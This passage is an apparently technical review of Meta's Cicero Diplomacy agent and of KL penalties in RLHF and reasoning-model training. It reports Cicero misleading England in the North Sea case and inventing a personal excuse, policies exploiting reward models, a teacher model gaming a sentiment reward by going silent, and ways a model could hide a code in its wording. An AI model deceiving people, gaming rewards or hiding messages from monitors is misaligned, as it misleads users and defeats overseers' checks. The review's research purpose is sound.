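The language model has 2.7 billion parameters and was pretrained on internet text, then trained by maximum likelihood on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games on the website webDiplomacy. Its input included the conversation so far, the board, recent orders and the sender's rating from 1 to 5. In play, Cicero always sets the rating to 5 so that the model imitates stronger players.

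### Labeling messages with moves

A model trained only on this input would write plausible Diplomacy messages with little connection to the agent's plans. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore added an intent, the set of moves for the sender and recipient that the message is about. The planner can supply an intent during play, but for training, every human message must be labeled with one. The game records contain only the players' final orders, which may not match a message's intent because the player may have lied or changed plans after sending it.

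The developers trained another model to predict moves from a conversation and used its predictions as labels. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes three improvements to this model. The developers started from a network already trained on Diplomacy dialogue. When labeling a message, they cut the conversation off after that message and added the line "I've entered those orders" from each player, so that the model would predict moves as if the players had agreed to the proposal. They also removed from its training data the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest, based on an estimate of how likely a player was to begin the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn".

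| Labeling model | Predictions that contained the moves in the message |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 77% |
| Started from a dialogue model | 87% |
| With added lines of agreement | 93% |
| Without the least truthful turns | 97% |

The test set had only 194 messages, so the last step corrected about eight of them.

Human lies remain in the language model's own training data. If a player falsely promised support into Belgium, the label should contain the promised support, not the order the player gave, so the language model can learn from the lie how people word an offer of support.

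### From a plan to a message

Cicero updates its plan every time it sends or receives a message. Its own part of the intent is the move it currently plans to play. For the recipient's part, it considers moves that the recipient is likely to play or would benefit from, and that people would plausibly discuss at that point. Of these, it picks the one best for itself.

Different intents produce different messages in the same position. When the model played England and the intent included moving an army to Belgium, it asked France to support the move. When the intent included moving that army to Norway instead, it offered to support France into Belgium.

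Let z be an intent and P(z|x) the probability that people in situation x would write about it. A model that imitates people without a planner writes message y with probability

ρ(y|x) = Σ P(y|x, z) · P(z|x)

Cicero instead uses a single planned intent, z\*. Since the sum includes the term for z\*,

P(y|x, z\*) / ρ(y|x) ≤ 1 / P(z\*|x)

The KL divergence from the imitation model is therefore at most −ln P(z\*|x). If people would discuss the plan one time in ten, the limit is 2.3 nats, however valuable the plan is. For a given plan, the game reward does not train the model to prefer one wording over another, so the choice between two paraphrases cannot become a code, as it can when the dialogue model itself is trained on reward.

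To test the intents, two expert players rated unfiltered messages in 126 situations.

| Model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| With the board and other game information | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| With intents as well | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

Adding intents made 12 more of the 126 messages consistent with the plan. Both raters had co-written the paper, although they did not know which model had written each message. They had also chosen interesting situations, so the error rates may differ in ordinary play.

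### How conversation changes the plan

Cicero plans with piKL, which looks for strong moves that stay close to an anchor. Cicero's anchor predicts moves from both the board and the conversation, so a message can change the plan. In one position, Cicero played France and offered England a truce. When England agreed, Cicero predicted with 85% probability that England's fleet would withdraw, and it moved its own fleet back. When England refused, Cicero put the probability of an attack at about 90% and kept its defenses in place.

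Without the planner, such an anchor model is easy to manipulate. In another position, the model gave a 94% probability that England would send an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium instead, though England had not agreed to this, and the model put the probability of Belgium at 85%. In human games, players usually send such thanks after a real agreement, so the model had learned to treat them as evidence of an agreement. piKL reduces the problem by also accounting for whether the move is good for England.

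Because conversations are private, Cicero runs the planner separately with each of the other six players, using only the messages that the pair has exchanged. It then combines the predictions and chooses the move a with the highest

value(a) + λ · ln ρ(a), with λ = 0.003

where ρ is the anchor. This λ is so small that the conversation has little influence on Cicero's own move. Suppose the conversation makes one move ten times as likely as another. Cicero still chooses the less likely move if it raises the expected final score by more than 0.7 percentage points. When predicting other players, Cicero generally uses a larger λ, so it expects them to act more in line with the conversation than it does itself.

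The values come from self-play with a KL penalty toward a fixed model of human moves. This model does not receive messages, but it predicts the moves of all seven players together, so it can reproduce the coordination that people achieved by talking. Against six agents that coordinated their moves, an agent using the resulting value network scored 55%, compared with 47% for one trained by the method behind Diplodocus. In a mixed group of agents that acted independently, it scored 22%, compared with 26% for the other agent.

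### Filtering the drafts

The language model still makes mistakes, so Cicero uses sixteen classifiers to check its drafts for nonsense before sending one. The developers trained the classifiers to tell human messages from faulty ones. To make the faulty messages, they swapped the names of countries and provinces in some, removed earlier messages so that a reply no longer fit, and hid half of the words in others and had a weaker model fill them in. Some classifiers specialize in numbers, negations or the explanations that follow words like "because".

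Cicero rejects a draft message if any classifier's nonsense score for it exceeds that classifier's threshold. On 362 expert-labeled messages, the classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense. In live games, they rejected 53% of drafts. Filtering this strictly could favor bland messages, but in a separate test it shortened the median message by only 7.3%.

Another filter checks whether a draft fits the intent. A model estimates the probability of Cicero's planned move with and without the draft, and the filter rejects the draft if it makes the move clearly less likely. In a test on 1,013 messages, 20 contradicted their intent. The filter caught 13 of these (65%) but also rejected about 240 of the others (24%).

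The value filter looks for strategic mistakes, such as revealing an attack to its target. For each of eight drafts, the planner predicts how the recipient would respond and what Cicero's planned move would then be worth. If the drafts differ enough, the filter removes the worst three and picks one of the others at random.

The game reward only slightly affects Cicero's choice of words, through the value network. Choosing from five of eight drafts can make a message at most 8/5 times as probable, which limits the divergence from the drafts' distribution to 0.47 nats. The developers also set the filter to act in only about 15% of cases. When experts had a preference between an accepted and a rejected message, they chose the accepted one 62% of the time.

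Simple rules remove other faults. In a sample of 1,330 drafts, they rejected 10% for being too short, 3.8% for repeating an earlier message, and 0.8% for containing one of about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "previous game", that suggested the model was inventing facts. Human players often chat about their lives or internet connections, and the model imitates this without having any facts to draw on.

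Some mistakes still get through. Meta's *CICERO* (2022) gives an example in which the agent asked Italy to move to Venice and later objected to the same move.

### Forty games against people

Cicero played 40 anonymous games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes for negotiation each turn. Its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked second among the 19 participants who played at least five games and won an eight-game tournament within the league. The website had told players that it took part in AI research, but they did not know they were facing an agent in these games. No player wrote during play that they suspected this, though one did afterward.

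These results measure the whole system, so they don't show how much the messages helped. On Reddit in December 2022, the team, posting as MetaAI_Official, said they had not tested a silent version against people because it would probably frustrate the human players and soon be recognized as a bot.

Brown and colleagues counted how often a player supported another player's move and the other player made that move. With the orders Cicero had planned before each conversation, this would have happened 2.1 times per game. With its final orders it happened 2.6 times, compared with 3.5 for the human players. This indirect evidence suggests that talking improved coordination, but not to the human level.

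The developers also ran games in which one version of Cicero faced six agents that imitated human moves and messages.

| Version | Average score against six imitation agents |
|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% |
| Without intents or filters | 35.5% |
| Without the nonsense filters | 35.8% |
| Without sending messages | 13.7% |
| With about four times as many messages | 50.4% |

The margins of error are one to two points. Sending messages helped greatly against the imitation agents, but the quality of the messages seemed to matter little. In human games, a player who sends many friendly messages usually gets friendly treatment, and the imitation agents had learned this association, so games against them are a poor test of dialogue. Against six copies of Cicero, sending more messages had almost no effect on the score.

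### How much the messages contributed

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested how much communication helps Cicero in 180 games, each played by seven copies of it. Three copies in each game could send messages, either in full English, limited to the parts about game actions, or drawn at random from old games. The best kind of communication gained an estimated 0.2 supply centers over random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), compared with 2.8 for playing France instead of Russia.

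This is strong evidence that Cicero's English has little effect on other copies of Cicero, but weaker evidence about its effect on people. The developers' tests suggest that taking part in the conversation matters in some settings. A version that neither sent messages nor used them in planning scored 10.5% against six ordinary copies that could all talk to each other, clearly below an equal share of 14.3%.

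Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games with people who knew that some opponents were machines. Two to four people played in each game, and copies of Cicero filled the other places. Cicero won 20 games. Its copies made up 59% of the players, so they would have won about 14 games if everyone had been equally strong.

Before each negotiation, people entered the moves they planned, and the researchers recorded Cicero's plans too. The researchers counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient made the suggested move without having planned it beforehand. They also used a program to find messages in which the sender committed to a move and then did not make it.

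| Sender and recipient | Suggestions that persuaded | Messages flagged as broken commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

Cicero persuaded people about half as often as human players did. Distrust may explain part of this gap, because players often recognized the agent. They suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. In a check, only about half of the messages the program flagged as broken commitments were real cases, so its figures for these are rough.

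Jonathan May, one of the researchers, was harsher in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), calling Cicero's messages "garbage" that did not reflect what it was doing. The low rate of broken commitments suggests that this is too strong for promises about particular moves. It may be a fairer description of Cicero's talk about alliances, which the program could not check.

### Honesty and changes of plan

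In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined transcripts of Cicero's games and concluded that it had learned to deceive. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve some outcome other than telling the truth, whether or not the system has beliefs or goals of its own. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England it would help defend that area against any invader. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack.

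The developers deny that Cicero lied on purpose. According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*, Mike Lewis, who had also led the 2017 negotiation study, wrote that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but "sometimes it changes its mind". On Reddit, team members said that the language model always receives the move Cicero actually plans, but acknowledged that Cicero might withhold its plans from a player it was about to attack.

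Park and colleagues reply that a change of mind cannot explain the North Sea case, because Cicero had planned the attack before it reassured England. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that the plan could technically have changed between messages, but argues that a commitment to honesty allows obvious betrayals if it can lapse after every message.

The design explains how Cicero could mislead people even though the reward never trained its language model to do so. The intent for a message from France to England contains moves for those two countries but not for Germany, so it cannot represent a promise to help if a third country attacks. Cicero therefore words such promises largely by imitating people, who sometimes make them falsely. The value filter can also remove drafts that would warn a player of an attack.

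Cicero's language model was trained on both honest and dishonest messages. Park and colleagues describe Cicero as trained on a "truthful" part of the data, but that is true only of the model that labeled messages with moves.

They also cite a case in which Cicero went offline for ten minutes and then told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. They suggest this may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. Imitation is a more likely explanation than strategy, since intents contain only moves and the developers had already found that the model invented details about its personal life.

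### The limits of intents

Bakhtin and colleagues considered intents that would also specify a message's tone or other countries' moves. Such intents are harder to label in human messages and harder for a planner to choose. They also increase the risk of giving the language model an input unlike anything in its training data.

This problem also arises with ordinary moves when the plan is hostile. People rarely tell a victim about an attack in advance, so the model has few examples of honest messages about one. In the earlier formula, P(z\*|x) is close to zero, and the limit on divergence is too loose to offer much protection.

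Cicero also predicts only how a message will affect the current turn, so it does not plan how to build trust or weigh the long-term harm of losing it. Its developers suspect that five-minute turns helped hide its errors. Longer negotiations would give people more time to question it.

The method needs a large archive of human conversations and actions that a program can attach to each message. Diplomacy moves suit this well, but much ordinary conversation has no equivalent. The method also requires a lot of computing power during play. To respond quickly, Cicero used a separate machine for its conversation with each of the six other players and another to update its orders.

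### Language-model agents since Cicero

More recent agents often use a general-purpose language model for both messages and moves. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software for testing any such model in the full game. The software prompts the model to summarize the negotiations, list its intended moves and state whether it will keep its agreements. The model does not receive the full conversation when it chooses its orders, so this summary has to link its messages to its moves. The prompts, rather than a reward from the game, adapt its messages to Diplomacy.

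*DipLLM* (2025) fine-tunes a language model to choose moves in Diplomacy games played without messages, so it provides no evidence about whether training for success would change how an agent negotiates.

*SPIN-Bench* (2025) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to annotate 1,864 messages from language models. More than 98% of each model's messages matched its stated objectives, but this is a weaker test than Cicero's, which compared messages with planned moves. Most models still lacked the flexibility of skilled human negotiators, and letting strong planners such as OpenAI's o1 negotiate often had counterintuitive effects on their play.

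*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) points out that many studies of language-model agents focus more on who wins than on the negotiations. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) instead uses Cicero's reward model to flag proposals that are likely deceptive. Because this check measures how much a proposal would harm the player who accepts it, it could flag a harmful offer even if the wording is fluent and friendly.

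## What the penalty achieves in training from human feedback

In RLHF, the KL penalty keeps the output fluent. As Ziegler and colleagues noted, it also keeps the policy near the texts on which the reward model is reliable. Fluency alone does not ensure this, since a fluent answer can still exploit an error in the reward model.

### Summaries that people stopped liking

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. People chose the better of two summaries about 65,000 times, and a reward model r learned from their choices by minimizing

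loss = −ln σ( r(better summary) − r(worse summary) )

where σ is the logistic function. The policy then trained on r with a KL penalty toward the supervised summarizer. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large.

The researchers trained policies against an earlier reward model, using a range of values of β, and had people compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. A little optimization improved the summaries. As the policies moved further from the anchor, human ratings fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually its scores correlated negatively with human preferences.

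At a KL divergence of 250 nats, the summary of a post about learning gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Summaries of unrelated posts contained the same misspelled phrases, such as "negatively effecting", though they still conveyed the rough gist. This is language drift toward the quirks of a reward model instead of a listener. Each summary had fewer than 48 tokens, so 250 nats is over 5 nats per token, and a typical token was at least 180 times as probable under the policy as under the anchor.

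Closeness to the anchor does not measure quality. Given two summaries from the largest model trained on human feedback, people preferred the one with the higher probability under the supervised model only 47% of the time. The reward model scored the preferred summary higher 62% of the time, but it was biased toward longer summaries, which a policy can exploit by writing more. When people edited summaries to make them both better and shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

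### True reward against distance

Measuring the decline precisely takes more human judgments than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimized answers for the proxy's score, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n selection, and scored the results with the gold model.

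Let d be the square root of KL(policy, anchor), and R the gain in gold reward over the anchor. Two formulas fit the results:

best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy model. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Beyond the peak, more optimization makes the answers worse. The gain falls to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

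Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 drafts, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 drafts, or about 10 nats. The other formula cannot be accurate very close to the anchor, because its slope there is infinite.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so true reward peaked higher. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A policy with five times as many parameters gained less from training but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gain, so a safe KL limit for one method can't be used to set the limit for the other.

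Random error in the proxy cannot explain the decline. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, and both average zero, then an answer with proxy score s has an expected true reward of

s · Var(true reward) / ( Var(true reward) + Var(noise) )

This grows more slowly than s but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length even when it no longer helps.

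### A penalty that acts like early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one, each run settled at some distance from the anchor, where its gold reward matched that of an unpenalized run at the same distance, whatever the value of β. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between apparent and true quality.

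In this setting, then, the penalty had the same benefit as stopping training early, and it helps only if β halts the policy before the peak. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be sensitive to their training settings. They also could not explain why PPO's limit on each update, which also slows the policy's movement away from the anchor, led to less over-optimization than an explicit penalty. The finding also concerns one fixed anchor, whereas the reset anchors that Ackermann and colleagues tested did improve summaries at an equal training reward.

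Fresh human feedback addresses the cause more directly. Suppose developers divide the distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model on the policy's current output before each one. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the reinforcement learning formula gives an extra gain of b · d · ln k. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it. It must fail for large k, because the stages become short and the formula does not hold at short distances.

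### Later tests

Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods train the policy directly on human comparisons, using the same link between rewards and probability ratios that DiCO uses for captions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well, so the formula's logarithmic term is not well established. Correcting for answer length did not reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse.

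Aouad and colleagues, whose experiments on reranking related quality to the number of comparisons M used to train the scorer, also studied an idealized KL penalty. They reweighted 8,192 sampled answers per prompt by e^(r/β) instead of picking the best one, and found the same slow growth with M. It persisted, with a slightly looser fit, when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. For normally distributed rewards, they prove a ceiling set by the data, in addition to the ceiling of σ · √(2K) for a policy K nats from the anchor:

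gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · ln(1 + 2pM) )

where σ is the standard deviation of true rewards and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling by only 37%.

Aouad and colleagues' rule is that divergence is useful only up to about ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the 65,000 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released, the limit is roughly 11 nats, far below the 250 nats at which the quality of the summaries collapsed. This limit is not a target for reinforcement learning, which Aouad and colleagues did not test and which needs more divergence for the same improvement.

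### Rare answers with enormous rewards

A small KL divergence can still allow a large change in the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the anchor is arbitrarily close to zero. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t.

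Their construction takes the answers that score above a high threshold t and raises their total share to c/t, for some constant c. The odds among the answers above the threshold stay the same, and so do the odds among those below it. Each promoted answer scores more than t, so the average reward rises by about c or more. The divergence is approximately

KL ≈ (c/t) · ln( (c/t) / Pr(score > t) )

The table shows the exact values for c = 10 and two example distributions. The anchor exceeds t with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed distribution and e^(−t) in the other.

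| Threshold t | Share of answers above t | KL with the heavy tail | KL with the exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.00 |

If the reward model's errors have a heavy tail but true quality does not, a tiny KL divergence leaves true quality almost unchanged, so the gain in reward comes from the errors. In the last row, the policy writes like the anchor in 9,999 of 10,000 answers, so a test of average fluency would not detect a problem.

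Optimizing a proxy reward can work much better when its errors have light tails. Suppose the reward is true quality V plus an independent error X. The optimal policy reweights outputs in proportion to e^((V+X)/β), which equals e^(V/β) · e^(X/β), so it reweights V exactly as it would if the reward had no errors. Lowering β then keeps raising true quality, as long as quality has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked approximately normal, except for Starling's scores for random strings, which were ambiguous. They also searched for the token strings that Starling would score highest. Using the best one in 1% of answers would put a policy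 13.35 nats from the Llama model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search gave no sign of a heavy tail, though it could not cover all possible strings.

The construction would also be hard to reach in practice, because reinforcement learning would be very unlikely ever to sample an answer above the threshold and reinforce it. In the last row of the table, the anchor produces such an answer once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that a bounded reward prevents the problem. But bounding the reward has a drawback if the real stakes are heavy-tailed. A trading agent with capped rewards, for example, would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

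Heavy tails are therefore unlikely to explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the reward model's errors depend on the quality of the answer, and they give an example with light tails. In the example, true quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model makes unbiased errors with a standard deviation of 2 on answers within one standard deviation of the average, and scores all other answers correctly. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers with large positive errors, and strict enough selection for high scores brings average quality back to where it started.

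### Simple behavior that an imitator cannot rule out

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) questions the model used in the KL penalty rather than the reward. Developers want the agent to behave like people, but the penalty can only keep it close to a model that imitates people. Suppose people never take a certain action, and the imitator takes it once in a thousand times. The imitation is excellent, with KL(people, imitator) at 0.001 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a KL penalty of zero, but KL(agent, people) is infinite.

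Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives shorter programs more prior weight. Each hypothesis has a variant in which people act the same way until some event first happens, then pursue maximal reward. Until that event happens, the variant fits the data as well as the original, so a variant whose program is Δ bits longer keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight. Once the event happens, an agent can switch to pursuing reward with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ · ln 2, or about 14 nats for 20 extra bits.

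More human data hardly helps, because it only raises the complexity of the simplest event that has never happened, and that complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues tested a related effect with the language model Mixtral. One copy continued the student's side of a conversation, and another, trained by reinforcement learning, played the teacher. The teacher was rewarded for the positivity of the student's replies, which a sentiment classifier scored from 0 to 1. A fixed penalty coefficient β had either stopped the teacher from learning or had little effect once the teacher found a good strategy, so they built a limit on total KL divergence into the policy, set at 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens.

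With 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5. The teacher also switched to single line spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it moved toward silence less successfully. GPT-3.5 judged the untrained model's teaching better than the 10-nat teacher's in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat teacher's in 89%.

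Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. A language model tends to continue a pattern, so after several empty turns the pretrained model also makes another empty turn likely. The KL penalty compares the agent with the pretrained model in the context the agent has created, so it weakens once the agent has established an odd pattern. Longer conversations with the same total limit had at least as large a share of empty turns, although their divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track total divergence rather than divergence per token.

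The experiment supports part of the theory. The KL penalty did not rule out silence, which is a simple behavior, but the theorem is about behavior that is simple because it maximizes reward. Mixtral, like every practical system, is also not an ideal Bayesian imitator. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge both points. Their result still applies to bounded rewards, so capping the reward would not avoid the problem they describe, though it does avoid the one in Kwa and colleagues' construction.

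They also defend KL against an alternative, a limit on total variation distance, which adds up the differences between probabilities. Under that limit, only reward-maximizing actions gain probability, even if the anchor imitates people perfectly. A KL limit at least rules out any action to which the anchor gives zero probability.

One proposed remedy is a different anchor, built from a set of plausible hypotheses about how people act. It gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns. If the set contains the true hypothesis, the agent's divergence from this anchor is at least as large as its divergence from people, so limiting the first also limits the second. The anchor's probabilities may add up to less than one, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an anchor for a large language model, and staying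 close to human behavior could limit how far an agent surpasses people.

### KL penalties in supervised fine-tuning

The penalty can also protect what a model learned from human feedback when developers later train it for something else. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on worked solutions to mathematics or programming problems. They measured changes in 15 areas, such as refusing harmful requests, telling the truth and following instructions. For two models with 3 billion parameters, they added β · KL(policy, original model) to the supervised loss. The table covers 112 results. A result counts as shifted if the change was statistically distinguishable from a change of less than 5 percentage points.

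| β | Average change (percentage points) | Results that shifted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 13 |

A strong penalty halved the average change, though it acted only on mathematics and programming text, not on the prompts used to test refusal or honesty. But that average counts improvements and declines alike. Across all four models, ordinary fine-tuning improved about as many results as it worsened, and the penalty also reduced the improvements. The comparison doesn't include how much mathematics or programming the penalized models learned, so part of the stability could come from learning less. Each setting also had only one training run.

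RLVR, with a β of only 0.005, changed the four models by an average of 1.53 points, compared with 4.96 for supervised training. The penalty probably explains little of this difference. RLVR trains on the model's own answers, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that this keeps a model closer to its starting point. The supervised runs here also used learning rates two to four times as high.

### Whether the anchor makes summaries neutral

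In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) blame the KL penalty for a change in the content of summaries. They trained two language models to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, and scored the emotional tone of the summaries with a classifier. Lower variance in these scores means that more summaries are neutral.

| Training | Variance in emotional tone |
|---|---|
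| Supervised only (the anchor) | 0.210 |
| PPO, β = 0.05 | 0.184 |
| PPO, β = 0.1 | 0.121 |
| PPO, β = 0.2 | 0.073 |

They conclude that the penalty is the main cause of neutral summaries. But a stronger penalty should bring the policy closer to the anchor, whose summaries were the most emotional in the table. At a high enough β, the variance has to return to the anchor's 0.210. It could fall before it rises, but the experiment includes neither a higher β that would show the rise nor a run without a penalty. Without repeated runs or error bars, a fault in training could also explain the result.

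Their other main evidence, that the KL term accounts for 82% of the pressure against emotional words, rests on a misreading of their own figures. The 82% is the share of the KL term's own influence on those words that was negative. The same share was 58% for the reward model and 75% for PPO's limit on updates. Because each percentage is calculated separately for its term, they do not show which term had the most influence overall.

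The summaries may still have become more neutral. Three people rated 50 pairs of summaries for emotional expression. Those from the model trained on human feedback averaged 2.1, compared with 3.4 for those from the supervised model. Weakening the penalty by 30% on emotional words raised the rating to 2.9 and the variance from 0.121 to 0.158. A reward model that gives cautious wording higher scores could explain the overall loss of emotion, but not why weakening the penalty would restore some of it. Measuring the policies' KL divergence from the anchor at each β would show whether the penalty was working as intended.

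## Reasoning models: weaker anchors and drifting chains of thought

RLVR rewards only the final answer, so a KL penalty is often the only part of the objective that favors ordinary language in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering. Yet many developers have made the penalty very small or removed it.

### Why developers weaken the penalty

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning with no supervised stage. Training rewarded correct answers and a format that separates the reasoning from the answer. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The KL coefficient β was only 0.001, and the developers replaced the anchor with the current policy every 400 steps, which gave 26 successive anchors over 10,400 steps.

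DeepSeek's researchers moved the anchor because thousands of training steps can take a policy far from its starting point, and they wanted to leave it room to explore. They also note that PPO sums the penalty over every word in a response, which may discourage long reasoning. If a policy diverges from its anchor by 0.05 nats per word, the total over 10,000 words is 500 nats. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the penalty would be 10, ten times the reward for a correct answer. With a β of 0.001, it would be 0.5.

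Another reason is that a checkable reward is harder to fool. A program that compares a number with the known solution ignores the style of the surrounding text, so the policy need not stay near texts that a reward model can judge reliably. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that learned reward models were prone to exploitation in large runs, so the developers did not use them for reasoning tasks. They needed them for general requests, but only used them in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning. Lambert also links the shrinking role of the KL penalty to the lower risk of over-optimization with verifiable rewards. But this removes only one reason for a penalty, since checking the final answer doesn't keep the reasoning coherent or in one language.

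DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO from 2025, leaves out the KL term. According to Lambert, GLM-5 (2026) and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 were also trained without it, in GLM-5's case because the developers wanted faster improvement. Lambert also shows a run with β = 0 on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, in which the reward climbed over about a million responses while the divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated. Lambert considers this pattern healthy. Some researchers still use a small penalty. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets β to 0.001 for tasks with checkable answers, but its main experiments on other tasks have no penalty.

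### Staying close to the sampling distribution

Agents that use tools, such as a command line, may take more than 20 turns to finish a task, and training may update the policy before they finish. The software that generates the text and the software that trains the model can also assign slightly different probabilities to the same words. Lambert reports that, for these agents, drift from the distribution that produced the samples has become a more pressing problem than drift from the original model.

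Lambert helped develop TMax, a training recipe for agents that work in a terminal. Training runs were stable with fewer than five turns and became increasingly unstable beyond ten. A small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe omits the penalty.

Newer methods instead limit how far each update moves the policy from the distribution that generated the text. PPO does this with the ratio of a word's new probability to its old one, but that ratio can misrepresent the size of the change. If a word's probability goes from 0.001 to 0.003, the ratio is 3, outside the common limits of 0.8 and 1.2, although the probability has risen by only 0.2 percentage points. If another word's probability goes from 0.9 to 0.75, the ratio is 0.83, within those limits, although the probability has fallen by 15 percentage points. DPPO estimates the difference in probability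 directly and skips words for which it is too large. GLM-5 and Kimi use filters with a similar purpose.

Like a moving anchor, these filters limit the speed of change and not the total distance from human language.

### Relaxing the penalty at critical tokens

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, propose weakening the penalty only where the pretrained model is uncertain. They trained a small GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out each step, and then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add eight-digit numbers. Most of the steps were familiar, but the model failed at a few "critical tokens", where it tended to treat the longer number as having fewer digits. An error at one of these tokens always led to a wrong answer, and the pretrained model was less certain there than elsewhere.

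They therefore multiply the penalty for each token by a measure of the anchor's certainty:

weighted penalty = Jᵏ · ln(π/ρ), with J = (H_max − H) / H_max

where H is the entropy of the anchor's prediction, H_max is the highest entropy possible, and k sets how strongly certainty matters. J is 1 if the anchor is certain of the next token and 0 if it considers all tokens equally likely. With the ordinary penalty, the probability of a correct choice at critical tokens often fell back toward its starting level. With the weighted penalty, it rose and stayed high, and the model solved clearly more problems. The gain held over a wide range of k.

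The evidence comes from one small model and one task. Vassoyan and colleagues also acknowledge that the method does not address overconfidence, since the penalty stays strong wherever the anchor assigns high probability to a wrong token.

The weighting also weakens the defense against language drift because it lowers the penalty wherever the anchor is uncertain. That includes places where two wordings are equally natural, and a speaker can hide a code in its choice between them. With a vocabulary of 32,000 words and two equally likely continuations, J is 0.93, so the penalty falls by half at k = 10 and to a thousandth at k = 100.

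### Mixed languages

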